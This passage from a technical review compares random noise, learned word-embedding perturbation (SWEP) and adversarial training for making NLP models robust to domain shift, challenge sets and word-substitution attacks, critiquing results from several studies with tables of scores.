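| Amazon | 72.16 | 70.10 | 72.38 | 72.20 |

SWEP gained 1.6 points on BioASQ and 0.9 on the New York Times. It made almost no difference on SQuAD and Amazon, and did worse than ordinary training on Reddit. Adversarial training lowered F1 on every set by 1.0 to 2.1 points.

The adversarial baseline is not a good stand-in for adversarial training as a whole. Lee and colleagues adapted it from work on images and ran it for five steps, far fewer than the original, to save computation. Five steps are not few for text, since FreeLB usually takes three. More importantly, FreeLB limits how far the word embeddings move, whereas this baseline limits how far the model's final-layer vectors move. The word embeddings can therefore move a long way as long as the final vectors stay close to their original positions.

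### Which parts of SWEP matter

Lee and colleagues removed or replaced parts of SWEP one at a time in ELECTRA-small to find out which ones contribute to its performance. The table gives F1 on the three sets they used, with ordinary training for comparison.

| Variant | BioASQ | New York Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54.32 | 82.93 | 72.06 |
| Fixed noise | 54.19 | 83.47 | 73.11 |
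| Full SWEP | 55.72 | 84.18 | 74.06 or 74.97 |
| Noise added instead of multiplied | 55.15 | 83.10 | 73.53 |
| Mean fixed at 1 | 54.29 | 83.68 | 73.65 |
| Variance fixed at 1 | 54.74 | 82.79 | 72.80 |
| No random draw | 54.38 | 83.60 | 73.31 |
| No KL term | 54.65 | 82.66 | 72.74 |
| No clean copy | 53.80 | 82.88 | 72.59 |

The paper reports two scores for full SWEP on Amazon, 74.06 in the main results and 74.97 in the ablation results, although the exact match is 60.89 in both. One of the two scores is probably a typo. SWEP leads the best reduced variant on Amazon by 0.4 points with the lower score and by 1.3 with the higher one.

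Every variant did worse than the full method on all three sets, which supports the design as a whole, but the individual comparisons are harder to interpret. Fixing the variance at 1 gives the noise ten times the prior's variance, so the drop may come from excessive noise rather than the loss of a learned variance. A fairer test would have fixed the variance at 0.1 and let the generator learn only the mean. The variant with variance fixed at 1 beat fixed noise on only two of the six scores, F1 on BioASQ and exact match on Amazon, although Lee and colleagues write that fixing either the mean or the variance still did slightly better than fixed noise.

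The test of additive noise has a similar problem. Its prior has mean 0 and variance α. If α stayed at 0.1, noise drawn from this prior would have a standard deviation of 0.32 in each coordinate. ELECTRA-small's embeddings have 128 coordinates, so the noise would have a length of about 3.6, probably several times that of the embedding. Multiplicative noise with the same variance moves an embedding by about a third of its length. The experiment shows that additive noise does worse with this prior, but a prior with a smaller variance might have closed the gap.

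The variant with no random draw simply multiplies each embedding by the learned mean. Its F1 was 0.1 to 0.2 points higher than that of fixed noise on all three sets. A learned rescaling of words seems to regularize ELECTRA-small about as well as random noise does, and combining the two works better than either.

Removing the KL term lowered F1 on the New York Times below that of ordinary training, as one would expect if the generator had learned to make the training answers easier to find. However, Lee and colleagues did not measure how much noise remained.

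### Where the perturbed words end up

Lee and colleagues matched perturbed vectors back to words and found that adversarial noise had changed about 20% of the words, while SWEP had changed almost none. They conclude that the generator learns how far it can move each word's vector without changing the word's meaning. Two features of the check weaken this conclusion.

The check compares products of embeddings, so stretching a vector by a fifth raises every product by a fifth and leaves the match unchanged. The generator seems to move words partly by stretching them, which the check cannot detect. In a separate analysis, the generator's average *μ* was between 1.22 and 1.25.

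Fixed noise would probably pass the check too. For an embedding of length 1 with 768 coordinates of similar size, multipliers drawn from the prior typically change its product with its own row of the table by only about 0.01. Noise that small seldom gives another word's row a larger product. The 20% figure therefore reflects the adversarial baseline, with its limit on the final layer, more than what the generator has learned.

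Better evidence of learning comes from comparing common and rare words. Rare words lie further from their neighbours in BERT's embedding space, so they have more room to move. Lee and colleagues grouped words by frequency in SQuAD and measured both distances:

| Frequency rank | Distance to nearest neighbours | Distance moved by SWEP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 101 to 500 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
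| 501 to 5,000 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 5,001 to 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.41 |

The generator moved rare words further, both in absolute terms and relative to the distance to their neighbours. But for this analysis, Lee and colleagues lowered the weight of the KL term to zero in the second pass through the data to make the differences easier to see, so the model that produced the F1 scores may show a weaker pattern.

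In an example passage, the generator added the least noise to "professor jerome green", which looks like a possible answer and is therefore where noise could do the most damage. Lee and colleagues write that they do not know why the amount of noise varies among the other words.

### Why replacing words can hurt

*SSMBA* (Ng, Cho and Ghassemi, 2020) is the main alternative to SWEP among methods that edit the text itself. It masks or randomly replaces some of a text's tokens and has a pre-trained language model fill them in, producing new sentences close to the original. Each new sentence either keeps the old label or gets one from a classifier trained on the original data.

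The method worked well on the tasks Ng and colleagues designed it for. When they trained RoBERTa on one genre of MNLI at a time and tested it on the others, with five random seeds, the method raised accuracy from 80.6% to 82.4%. In sentiment classification, it raised average accuracy on unfamiliar domains by 0.7 to 1.1 points. They also tested translation from German to Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland, using the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation. For models trained on other kinds of text, the method raised the score on blog posts from 12.2 to 14.7.

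This augmentation mostly hurt performance in question answering. Lee and colleagues masked 25% of the tokens and sampled eight versions of each example, which produced 426,266 additional examples, about five times the size of SQuAD's training set. BERT's F1 fell on all six test sets, by 1.8 points on the new Wikipedia questions and by 5.3 on BioASQ. T5-small's F1 also fell on all six, by 0.3 to 2.6 points.

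Differences between the tasks explain much of the contrast. A review usually stays positive or negative when some of its words change, and a classifier can relabel it if it does not. Ng and colleagues still saw a gain on product reviews after corrupting 95% of the tokens. An answer in SQuAD is a specific stretch of the passage, so it may be wrong or missing after a language model rewrites the words around it.

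But a change of meaning can't be the whole explanation, because ELECTRA-small trained on the same kind of altered text and gained 0.9 points on SQuAD and on the new Wikipedia questions. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to SSMBA, because Lee and colleagues report only results with 25% of tokens corrupted, while Ng and colleagues tuned that share for each dataset.

Editing only the question is less risky, since the passage and the answer stay intact. Gokhale and colleagues made random word-level edits to questions, such as swaps, deletions and synonym replacements. This raised in-domain accuracy and helped on some but not all of the unfamiliar datasets.

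### The comparison with 240,422 generated questions

Another way to get more training data is to generate questions from unlabelled text. Lee and colleagues claim that SWEP, trained on SQuAD alone, outperforms a BERT model trained first on 240,422 synthetic question-answer pairs, for two passes, and then on SQuAD. The pairs came from Info-HCVAE, a generator that two of the same researchers had helped to build. Using both methods together worked better than either alone.

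This claim appears in the paper's abstract shortly after a mention of five target domains, but the comparison used half of SQuAD's own validation set, so it doesn't show whether SWEP or synthetic questions help more on unfamiliar text. In another experiment, models trained on 10% to 80% of SQuAD's questions did better with SWEP than with ordinary training, both on SQuAD and on Amazon, an unfamiliar source. With 10%, about 8,700 questions, the gain was about one point.

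Synthetic questions can help on new domains when a larger model supplies the answers. Sultan and colleagues trained BERT-base to reproduce the outputs of BERT-large, a technique called knowledge distillation, and average F1 on six unfamiliar datasets rose from 53.1 to 56.2. Adding 500,000 synthetic questions per source dataset raised it to 57.6. On BioASQ, the total gain was 1.7 points, close to the 1.95 that SWEP achieved, but the method required a larger model and several question generators.

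Scores from the two studies can't be compared directly. Ordinary BERT-base scored 51.7 on BioASQ after training on five datasets in Sultan and colleagues' experiments, and 59.8 after training on SQuAD alone in Lee and colleagues'. That eight-point difference is four times SWEP's gain.

Sultan and colleagues argue that small models fail on new domains because they underfit, meaning they have not learned enough from the training data. This conflicts with the reasoning behind adding noise, since SWEP assumes that a model fails on new domains because it has fitted its training data too closely. In Sultan and colleagues' experiments, methods that discourage the model from relying on features of one domain gained only about half a point.

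They trained on several sources at once, which makes overfitting to any one of them less likely, so their result does not rule out that noise helps when training on a single source. The same result could explain what happened with T5-small. Most kinds of noise lowered that model's scores on both SQuAD and other sources, as one would expect if it were already underfitting.

### What came after SWEP

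A word's neighbours can also determine how much noise it gets, without a trained generator. In *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2022) choose random words and replace each one's embedding with the average of its nearest neighbours' embeddings. A word with distant neighbours therefore tends to move further, which is the same pattern SWEP's generator learned. Averaging about four neighbours worked best. The paper also adds a penalty for differences between the outputs of BERT's attention layers on the clean and the altered text.

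The method raised BERT-base's F1 from 52.9 to 57.0 on the harder version of Adversarial SQuAD. The replacement alone added 0.1 points and the consistency penalty alone added 1.5, so the perturbation did little without the penalty. On paraphrased questions, F1 rose from 85.3 to 86.3. With BERT-large, the method gained 2.0 points on Adversarial SQuAD but lost 1.5 on ordinary SQuAD questions. These tests cover distracting sentences and changed wording, and Xu and colleagues did not test other domains.

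The closest successor to SWEP is DiverseQA, introduced in *Unsupervised Question Answering via Answer Diversifying* (Nie, Huang and colleagues, 2022). It trains question answering without human-written questions, using question-answer pairs that a program builds from Wikipedia text. Like SWEP's, its generator multiplies each embedding by a learned random vector. DiverseQA also trains a second network to recognize the answer's type, such as a name or a verb phrase, from that vector, so that the noise depends on the answer type.

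The learned noise alone raised BERT-base's exact match on SQuAD only from 52.1 to 52.3 and left F1 at 64.0. Adding the answer-type network raised the scores to 52.9 and 64.6. Using more varied answers in the training data had a much larger effect, raising F1 from 59.3 to 64.0.

This is consistent with the results of Lee and colleagues, because the training data were different. Many of the generated questions are ungrammatical or have doubtful answers, and the likelihood term keeps the answer recoverable even when it is wrong. Nie and colleagues also measured the separate contributions only on SQuAD, so their work does not show whether learned noise helped on the biomedical and news questions they used to test the full system.

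No independent team appears to have repeated SWEP's tests on other domains, although the code is public. Work on larger models has mostly returned to noise that doesn't depend on the word. In its survey of noise methods, *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) gives NEFTune's uniform noise as its example for embeddings and mentions learned noise only for a network's weights. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) adds noise to the layers where the signal is weakest relative to the noise, but applies the same rule to every word in a layer. This method often beat fine-tuning without noise when the researchers had tuned the strength and the choice of layers.

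## Which does better on new domains, random noise or adversarial training?

In tests on BERT, whether random noise or adversarial training did better on new domains varied by dataset. On challenge sets, adversarial training gained more than twice as much as random noise. Random noise takes less training time.

### The same loss with and without a search

Cheng and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They fine-tuned BERT-base with two versions of a consistency loss. One moved each token's embedding by 0.001 in a random direction, and the other searched for the direction that changed the output most. They ran each version with three measures of disagreement (KL, squared Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon). They used in-domain scores to choose each version's learning rate, number of epochs and penalty weight from the same options.

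| Training | BioASQ (F1) | IMDb (accuracy) | Adversarial SQuAD, harder version (F1) | HANS (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.1 | 87.7 | 54.0 | 58.4 |
| Random, KL | 59.2 | 88.7 | 55.2 | 59.9 |
| Random, Hellinger | 60.0 | 88.7 | 57.8 | 60.0 |
| Random, Jensen-Shannon | 58.3 | 88.3 | 56.0 | 61.5 |
| Adversarial, KL | 60.1 | 86.7 | 60.6 | 67.7 |
| Adversarial, Hellinger | 60.7 | 87.4 | 60.1 | 63.2 |
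| Adversarial, Jensen-Shannon | 61.8 | 88.3 | 58.5 | 64.6 |
| Ordinary, BERT-large | 63.5 | 88.3 | 59.3 | 67.9 |

Averaged over BioASQ and IMDb, the two tests of domain shift, random noise gained 0.9 to 1.9 points over ordinary training and adversarial search gained 1.0 to 2.6. But the two datasets gave opposite results. On BioASQ, all three adversarial versions beat all three random ones, though in one case by only 0.1 points. On IMDb, every random version beat ordinary training, while adversarial search lost 1.0 point with KL and 0.3 with squared Hellinger, and gained 0.6 with Jensen-Shannon.

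Cheng and colleagues conclude that random noise is particularly effective against domain shift because it helped on both datasets. They suspect that the perturbation direction that hurts the model most on the training text may not be the one to guard against in other domains. This explanation fits the IMDb results, but on BioASQ, where the shift is much larger, adversarial training helped more than random noise.

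The BioASQ gains may also come from the model declining to answer less often, rather than from a better understanding of biomedical text. Cheng and colleagues trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, so their model also learned when to decline. The BioASQ questions all have answers, so a model that declined less often would score higher. Two results support this explanation. The unweighted sensitivity penalty lowered F1 on SQuAD 2.0 by 2.3 points but raised it on BioASQ by 3.7, more than any random noise did. Ordinary BERT also scored 59.8 on BioASQ when Lee and colleagues trained it only on answerable questions, compared with 57.1 in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

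The IMDb gains are small compared with the differences between research groups' results. Yi and colleagues' ordinary BERT scored 90.1% on the same test, higher than any score in the table. Cheng and colleagues report one score per method, without the spread across random seeds.

Adversarial search beats random noise much more clearly on challenge sets. Averaged over HANS and two versions of Adversarial SQuAD, adversarial search gained 4.4 to 6.8 points and random noise gained 1.4 to 3.1. With KL, adversarial search brought BERT-base to 67.7% on HANS, almost level with BERT-large. Random noise reached at most 61.5% on HANS, where guessing gives about 50%.

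That advantage depended on having enough labels. When Cheng and colleagues removed half of the labels, ordinary training scored 51.5% on HANS, random noise 51.8% to 53.8%, and adversarial search 51.8% to 54.3%. Adversarial search still helped in-domain, scoring 92.1% to 92.4% on SST-2 with half of the labels, about the same as ordinary training with all of them (92.3%).

With adversarial search, KL gave the best results on challenge sets and the worst on IMDb. Cheng and colleagues suggest that an asymmetric measure is better at stopping a model from learning shortcuts. A simpler explanation is the strength of the penalty, since KL penalizes small changes about four times as heavily as Jensen-Shannon at the same weight. The largest weight they tried was 10, and Jensen-Shannon would have needed a weight of 40 to match KL at 10. A stronger penalty could remove more of both the shortcuts and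 the useful signal.

The steps were tiny, which suggests that dropout accounts for much of the gain from random noise. If so, the experiment compared a penalty for sensitivity to dropout with the same penalty plus an adversarial perturbation.

### Yelp reviews and word-substitution attacks

Altinisik and colleagues tested models on new domains and against word-substitution attacks separately, but did not test random noise. They fine-tuned BERT on film reviews, either the long ones in IMDb or the short ones in the smaller Movie Reviews (MR) set, and tested it on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses. They then attacked the models with four programs that substitute words in the film reviews.

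Their two embedding methods used three search steps to find each perturbation and limited its length to 0.003. One trained the model to predict the correct labels of the perturbed texts, and the other used a consistency loss. They compared these with three kinds of word-level adversarial training and two methods that add rewritten texts before training: SSMBA and back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back.

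| Training | Yelp accuracy, trained on IMDb | Yelp accuracy, trained on MR | Average attack success, IMDb | Average attack success, MR | Minutes, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.24 | 87.06 | 63.8 | 62.0 | 79 |
| Embeddings, labels | 92.11 | 88.16 | 66.2 | 60.5 | 158 |
| Embeddings, consistency | 92.09 | 81.80 | 71.4 | 61.5 | 163 |
| Words, A2T | 89.97 | 83.62 | 59.5 | 56.1 | 1,601 |
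| Words, A2T with a masked language model | 89.15 | 81.79 | 49.2 | 57.2 | 1,494 |
| Words, BERT-Attack | 90.04 | 80.41 | 52.6 | 56.1 | 1,495 |
| SSMBA | 91.17 | 87.72 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 113 |
| Back-translation | 91.50 | 87.77 | 41.6 | 56.5 | 211 |

Adversarial training on the labels of perturbed embeddings gave the best Yelp accuracy from both sources, with gains of 0.9 and 1.1 points. Word-level training lowered Yelp accuracy in all six cases, by 1.2 to 6.7 points, but it also lowered the average success rate of attacks by 4.3 to 14.6 points. Altinisik and colleagues think accuracy fell because some word swaps change a review's meaning, so the model learns from wrong labels.

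*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, which introduced A2T, reports the opposite effect on accuracy. In its experiments with BERT and RoBERTa, A2T could improve accuracy both in-domain and on other domains. Altinisik and colleagues say they used the settings from the original papers, and the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

The consistency variant was much less reliable than training on labels. After training on MR, it scored 86.5% on MR, 1.2 points above ordinary BERT, but only 81.8% on Yelp, 5.3 points below it. Other sentiment experiments show a similar pattern. The consistency loss with adversarial search lowered accuracy on IMDb in two of Cheng and colleagues' three versions, and it raised the error rate on short film reviews in Miyato and colleagues' 2016 work. Label-based adversarial training gained 1.4 points in Yi and colleagues' test on IMDb. Unlike the label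 loss, a consistency loss does not correct wrong answers, so part of the apparent difference between random noise and adversarial search may come from the choice of loss.

The shift to Yelp was also mild. Ordinary BERT trained on MR scored 85.3% on MR and 87.1% on Yelp, so the new domain was, if anything, easier. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, found that earlier studies commonly used shifts that were too easy to measure robustness accurately. Label-based training also raised accuracy on MR by 1.3 points, so the gains on Yelp may simply reflect a better sentiment classifier.

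Averaged across word-substitution attacks, the embedding methods gave almost no protection on MR and made the model easier to attack on IMDb, but results varied widely between attacks. On MR, label-based training cut the success rate of the A2T attack from 33.8% to 20.9%, the best result of any method, but raised that of the TextFooler attack from 82.1% to 87.8%. Embedding-space training flattens the gradients that A2T relies on, which may misdirect it, whereas TextFooler does not need gradients.

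This seems to conflict with the experiments of Li, Xu and colleagues, in which FreeLB protected BERT, but their perturbation limits, 0.01 to 1, were much larger than 0.003. The results are also evidence against the claim by Zhu and colleagues that an attacker who perturbs embeddings is strictly stronger than one who changes words, at least when the perturbation limit is 0.003.

Back-translation is the exception to any simple trade-off. It lowered the average attack success on IMDb from 63.8% to 41.6%, more than any adversarial method did, and slightly improved accuracy on Yelp for models trained on either source dataset. On IMDb, it took 2.7 times as long as ordinary training, compared with about 20 times for word-level training.

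Altinisik and colleagues attribute the better generalization of embedding-space training to more specialized neurons. They fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech, found the neurons most associated with each part of speech, and checked whether the words that activated those neurons most belonged to it. Over eight parts of speech, 33 of 71 words matched after ordinary training and 48 of 73 after label-based adversarial training. However, each part of speech had only 5 to 18 words, and for past-tense verbs the matches fell from five of five to none. The analysis also used models trained to label parts of speech, so it cannot show why the sentiment models did better on Yelp.

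### Standard benchmarks favour the cheaper method

Two studies argue that random noise makes adversarial search unnecessary, but they tested noise mostly on standard benchmarks. Pereira and colleagues compared RAPT, which adds random noise to an early layer of BERT-base, with the adversarial method SMART on GLUE. Averaged over five random seeds and all tasks, RAPT scored 85.1 on the development sets, SMART and noise on the embeddings alone both scored 84.9, and ordinary training scored 84.5. On the test sets, embedding noise scored 81.9, RAPT 81.8, SMART 81.6 and ordinary training 81.1.

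A gap of 0.2 points over eight tasks is too small to rank the two methods. RAPT's clear advantage was its 22% shorter training time. Pereira and colleagues did not run a test designed to measure OOD accuracy. The closest is the "mismatched" part of MNLI, whose sentence pairs come from genres absent from the training data. On its test set, ordinary BERT scored 83.2%, SMART 84.2% and RAPT 84.7%. Ordinary BERT scored only one point higher on the familiar genres, and on the development sets it did slightly better on the unfamiliar ones, so this shift was mild too.

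Aghajanyan and colleagues found a similar tie with RoBERTa-large. On MNLI, the best of ten runs with R3F, their random-noise method, scored 91.1%, the same as the adversarial method SMART. They also trained a multilingual model on English inference pairs and tested it in 15 languages, 14 of which it had not seen in that training. R3F raised average accuracy from 80.9% to 81.2%, and its variant R4F raised it to 81.4%, but both lowered accuracy in Swahili by more than a point. This test did not include an adversarial method.

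In the second, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, froze it and trained only a final linear layer on each of six other tasks. The models trained with random noise consistently did better than those trained with SMART, which suggests that they kept more of what they learned in pre-training. Because this tests new tasks, it gives little evidence of how the models would do on SST-2's own task with reviews from a new source.

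### Why the ranking changes with the test

The table shows the gains over ordinary training. All figures are in percentage points except the training times, which come from Pereira et al. and Altinisik et al. For attacks, a negative number is an improvement because fewer attacks succeeded.

| Kind of test | Study | Random noise | Adversarial, embeddings | Adversarial, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
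| In-domain, GLUE | Pereira and colleagues | +0.6 | +0.4 | – |
| In-domain, four tasks | Cheng and colleagues | +0.7 to +1.1 | +1.4 to +1.8 | – |
| Domain shift, BioASQ | Cheng and colleagues | +1.2 to +2.9 | +3.0 to +4.7 | – |
| Domain shift, IMDb | Cheng and colleagues | +0.6 to +1.0 | −1.0 to +0.6 | – |
| Domain shift, Yelp | Altinisik and colleagues | – | −5.3 to +1.1 | −6.7 to −1.2 |
| Challenge sets | Cheng and colleagues | +1.4 to +3.1 | +4.4 to +6.8 | – |
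| Attack success rate | Altinisik and colleagues | – | −1.5 to +7.6 | −14.6 to −4.3 |
| Training time (ordinary = 1) | | 1.25 | 1.6 to 2.1 | 12 to 20 |

Adversarial search often finds a direction that reflects a cue the model relies on heavily. Such cues cause the errors on challenge sets, so a penalty in that direction may weaken shortcuts such as word overlap, whereas random noise hardly affects any single cue.

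A new domain usually differs in vocabulary, length and style together rather than in a single misleading cue, and the embedding direction the model is most sensitive to may still be useful there. In a sentiment model, that direction is probably close to the difference between "good" and "bad", which matters as much in long IMDb reviews by ordinary viewers as in short reviews by experts. Adversarial training would reduce accuracy on IMDb if it weakened the model's response to that difference. Mild random noise avoids this risk, but it also helps less when the model depends on a bad shortcut.

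Training on swapped words prepares a model for the larger changes in embeddings that word-substitution attacks cause, but it also introduces some wrong labels. The explanation fits the results but remains a conjecture, because none of these experiments measured which cues the search had found.

Estimates of training time also depend on the method used. Altinisik and colleagues write that embedding methods are about 1.5 times slower than ordinary fine-tuning, but their measured times are 2.0 to 2.1 times as long on IMDb and 1.7 to 1.8 times as long on MR. Aghajanyan and colleagues' formula, which counts passes, gives a higher figure: FreeLB with three steps needs four times the computation of ordinary training. Measured ratios are lower, probably because some work, such as loading data, does not grow with the number of passes.

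Extra computation could instead go toward a larger model. Ordinary BERT-large scored an average of 3.5 points higher than BERT-base on BioASQ and IMDb, a bigger gain than any perturbation method produced. But a larger model needs more computation every time it runs, while perturbation adds computation only in training.

### Adversarial training when only a few weights can change

All of the BERT comparisons above update the whole model. People who adapt larger models often train only a small number of weights, which is called parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT). The best-known form is LoRA, which keeps each weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

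W = W₀ + AB

For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 12, *A* and *B* contain 18,432 numbers in total, compared with 589,824 in W₀. Two other forms are adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted into the network, and BitFit, which trains only the constant terms that each layer adds to its output.

*Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) combines these methods with a one-step adversarial search, in a method called SDBN. SDBN trains normally for three passes through the data. It then runs the model on the clean text and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings. It moves each embedding coordinate by 0.0001 in the direction of its gradient's sign, runs the model on the result and updates the trainable weights using only that loss. If the perturbed loss is lower than the clean loss, SDBN divides the step by ten and tries again.

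The gains were largest when data were scarce. On Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 types, BERT-base with LoRA scored as follows, averaged over five random seeds:

| Share of training data | LoRA | LoRA with SDBN |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91.56 | 91.77 |
| 50% | 89.05 | 89.92 |
| 20% | 82.47 | 84.81 |
| 10% | 66.42 | 72.86 |
| 5% | 36.29 | 43.30 |

With DeBERTa-v3, a later model of the same type, and a small part of Banking77, SDBN raised accuracy on clean questions by 23.6 points for LoRA, 16.0 for BitFit and 13.3 for adapters, but by only 1.3 for full fine-tuning, which can change all weights. Cohen and colleagues suggest that training few weights focuses the adversarial signal, while full fine-tuning overfits the adversarial examples.

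Unfinished training is another possible explanation. A thousand examples in batches of 32 make only about 32 updates per pass, and a LoRA model that gets a third of its answers wrong on clean questions has probably not learned the task yet. The perturbation is also tiny, with a length of about 0.003 for a 768-dimensional token embedding. If such a small step adds 23.6 points, it may be speeding up learning more than making the model robust. Training the ordinary LoRA model for longer would test this.

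The results are also sensitive to the perturbation size. On a thousand Banking77 examples, the model scored 72.9% with a step of 0.0001 per coordinate. It scored 67.4% with a step ten times smaller, 63.0% with one ten times larger, and only 4.4% with a step of 0.01. The best score matches SDBN's in the main comparison (the 10% row above), so Cohen and colleagues seem to have chosen the step on the same data they used to report the result. That would make the gain on Banking77 look somewhat larger than it is.

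Cohen and colleagues compared SDBN with ordinary LoRA and with the random noise of NEFTune in two low-data tests of domain shift. They trained multilingual BERT to classify 270 sentences of Egyptian Arabic and tested it on other dialects. They also trained DeBERTa-v3-large on 77 inference pairs from fiction and tested it on another genre, using 20 random seeds. SDBN scored highest in both tests. In the inference test, NEFTune came second, ahead of ordinary LoRA.

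This is the most direct recent evidence that an adversarial search beats random noise on new domains. But SDBN also scored highest on the original dialect and genre, so its lead on the new ones may come from learning the task better from so few examples. Cohen and colleagues explain the gain with a two-dimensional map of embeddings in which regions drawn around Yelp reviews contain Amazon reviews. Such maps distort distances, though, and a step of 0.0001 per coordinate is far too small to turn a Yelp review into an Amazon one.

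Random and adversarial noise both gave little protection against typing errors. An error that splits a word into several tokens moves the input far outside the region that small perturbations cover. On a task of classifying how two words are related, deleting one character lowered the accuracy of ordinary LoRA from 89.8% to 60.7%. On the damaged text, SDBN scored 60.8% and NEFTune 61.2%. A variant called SDBN-h scored 65.1%. It generates every version of the text with one altered character and uses the gradient to choose the one likely to raise the loss most.

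It is less clear where to add the noise. In SDBN, perturbing the first, fifth or tenth layer of BERT gave 6% to 7% accuracy, compared with 58% for perturbing the embedding layer. Pereira and colleagues, however, found that BERT tolerated random noise well in its first three layers. The methods differ in many ways, but accuracy this low suggests that SDBN's training failed at these settings, so the result is weak evidence that deeper layers are always the wrong place for noise.

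### Comparisons on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters

Cohen and colleagues found their embedding-space method less effective on models that generate text. They developed another variant, SDBN-p, which does not perturb the embeddings. GPT-5.2 writes five or ten altered versions of each training example, with paraphrases and typing errors, and the model is trained on the version with the highest loss. They compared SDBN-p with NEFTune, FreeLB and SMART, using LoRA and only 200 training examples. They scored SQuAD by exact match and TweetQA, a set of questions about tweets, by F1.

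| Test | Ordinary | NEFTune | FreeLB | SMART | SDBN-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, Llama 3.2 (1B) | 58.9 | 59.7 | 57.0 | 52.6 | 59.8 |
| SQuAD, Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 58.0 | 58.1 | 53.9 | – | 72.8 |
| The same with typing errors | 47.4 | 47.9 | 49.3 | – | 69.0 |
| TweetQA, Llama 3.2 (1B) | 65.5 | 66.9 | – | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| TweetQA, Llama 2 (7B) | 68.1 | 69.3 | 76.6 | 66.7 | 80.8 |

Random noise from NEFTune never lowered a score in this table, but scores rose by only 0.1 to 1.4 points. FreeLB gained 8.5 points on TweetQA with Llama 2 and lost 4.1 on SQuAD with Qwen. SMART did worse than ordinary training in two of the three tests that included it. As with BERT on IMDb and BioASQ, random noise is the safer choice, and adversarial training can raise or lower scores much more. However, none of these tests measures performance on a new domain, because the altered questions come from the same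 datasets.

SDBN-p had the highest score in every row, but the comparison is uneven. Its training data included new text from a much stronger model, with typing errors like those in some of the tests.

Nam, Kim and Jeong (2025), in *Learning from the Undesirable*, tested a different kind of unfamiliar input. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), then tested whether the models kept their skills in general knowledge, reasoning and helpfulness. Their method, LfU, adds extra weights to the model and changes them in one step that raises the training loss. It then penalizes the model if this step changes its internal representations. This is an adversarial consistency loss, but it perturbs the model's inner layers instead of its word embeddings.

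Both methods had small effects outside mathematics. Averaged over the four models and the three areas, NEFTune scored 0.1 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning and LfU 0.7 points higher. On mathematics, the average gains were 1.1 and 1.8 points. LfU took three times as long per step as ordinary fine-tuning. A faster version, which adds one learned vector to the output of each layer, took 1.7 times as long. With Llama 3.1, this version scored 53.2 on mathematics, slightly below NEFTune's 53.4. On helpfulness, it scored 48.5, compared with 44.3 for NEFTune and 44.1 for ordinary fine-tuning.

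## What has been found in translation, entity recognition and other tasks?

Researchers have also tried perturbation in translation, summarization, entity recognition, transfer between languages, language modelling and program code. Much of this work measures only in-domain accuracy. The out-of-distribution tests use damaged sentences, misleading names, new languages, new kinds of text and renamed variables.

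### Translation

In *Rethinking Perturbations in Encoder-Decoders for Fast Training*, Takase and Kiyono (2021) examined whether adversarial perturbation is worth the extra training time in translation. They trained models on 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and tested them on news articles from seven years. Their adversarial method perturbs the embeddings with one gradient step and adds a consistency loss.

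They compared it with three methods that need less computation and alter about 10% of the tokens. Word dropout sets a token's vector to zero. Uniform replacement swaps the token for a random word from the vocabulary. Similar-word replacement also draws a random word, but is more likely to pick words whose embeddings have a high product with the original word's.

The table gives BLEU scores for the larger of their two standard models. For the columns with swapped words, they replaced words in the English sentence with random vocabulary words and kept the original reference translation.

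| Training | Clean text | 5% of words swapped | 10% of words swapped | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.88 | 21.94 | 17.80 | 1.0 |
| Adversarial | 27.34 | 22.43 | 18.08 | 3.0 |
| Word dropout | 27.52 | 22.84 | 18.56 | 1.0 |
| Uniform replacement | 27.57 | 23.14 | 18.93 | 1.0 |
| Similar-word replacement | 27.37 | 25.34 | 23.13 | 1.1 |
| Similar-word replacement and word dropout | 27.57 | 25.60 | 23.58 | 1.1 |

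All the methods that need little compute beat adversarial training on both clean and damaged text. Adversarial training gained 0.5 points on clean text and 0.3 points with 10% of the words swapped, so it seems to have made the model slightly better at translation in general but no better at handling damage. Replacing words with similar ones gained 0.5 points on clean text and 5.3 on the most damaged text.

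That last result is odd because uniform replacement trains the model on the same kind of damage as in the test, yet it gained only 1.1 points there. Takase and Kiyono do not explain the difference, so it is hard to predict whether similar-word replacement would help as much with other kinds of damage.

Adversarial training did best when data were scarce. With 160,000 German-English pairs, it scored 36.09, compared with 35.64 for word dropout and 35.22 for ordinary training, but it took about twice as long. When Takase and Kiyono gave word dropout twice as many training steps, it reached 36.06, and similar-word replacement combined with word dropout reached 36.22.

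Takase and Kiyono tested sentences with random words in them, but no text from a new domain. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that BLEU drops drastically outside the training domain, and that on average 35% of the translations there were hallucinations, which read well but have little to do with the source. Reconstruction, which trains the model so that the source sentence can be recovered from its translation, was the most successful remedy tested and lowered the share to 29%. The closest evidence that perturbation helps in new domains comes from Ng and colleagues, who improved the translation of Romansh blog posts with a method that rewrites sentences, changing words rather than embeddings.

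### Summarization and grammar correction

In summarization, adversarial training failed for Takase and Kiyono because the loss exploded with every random seed they tried. They judged that searching for better settings would take too much computation. The methods that need less computation worked on Gigaword, where the model writes a headline from the first sentence of a news article. Uniform replacement raised ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, from 39.20 to 39.81.

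They also trained on headlines and tested on 500 news sentences from another collection, DUC 2004, which has human-written summaries. The change of source is mild, and the effects were small. Word dropout raised ROUGE-1 from 32.80 to 33.06, and uniform replacement lowered it to 32.56.

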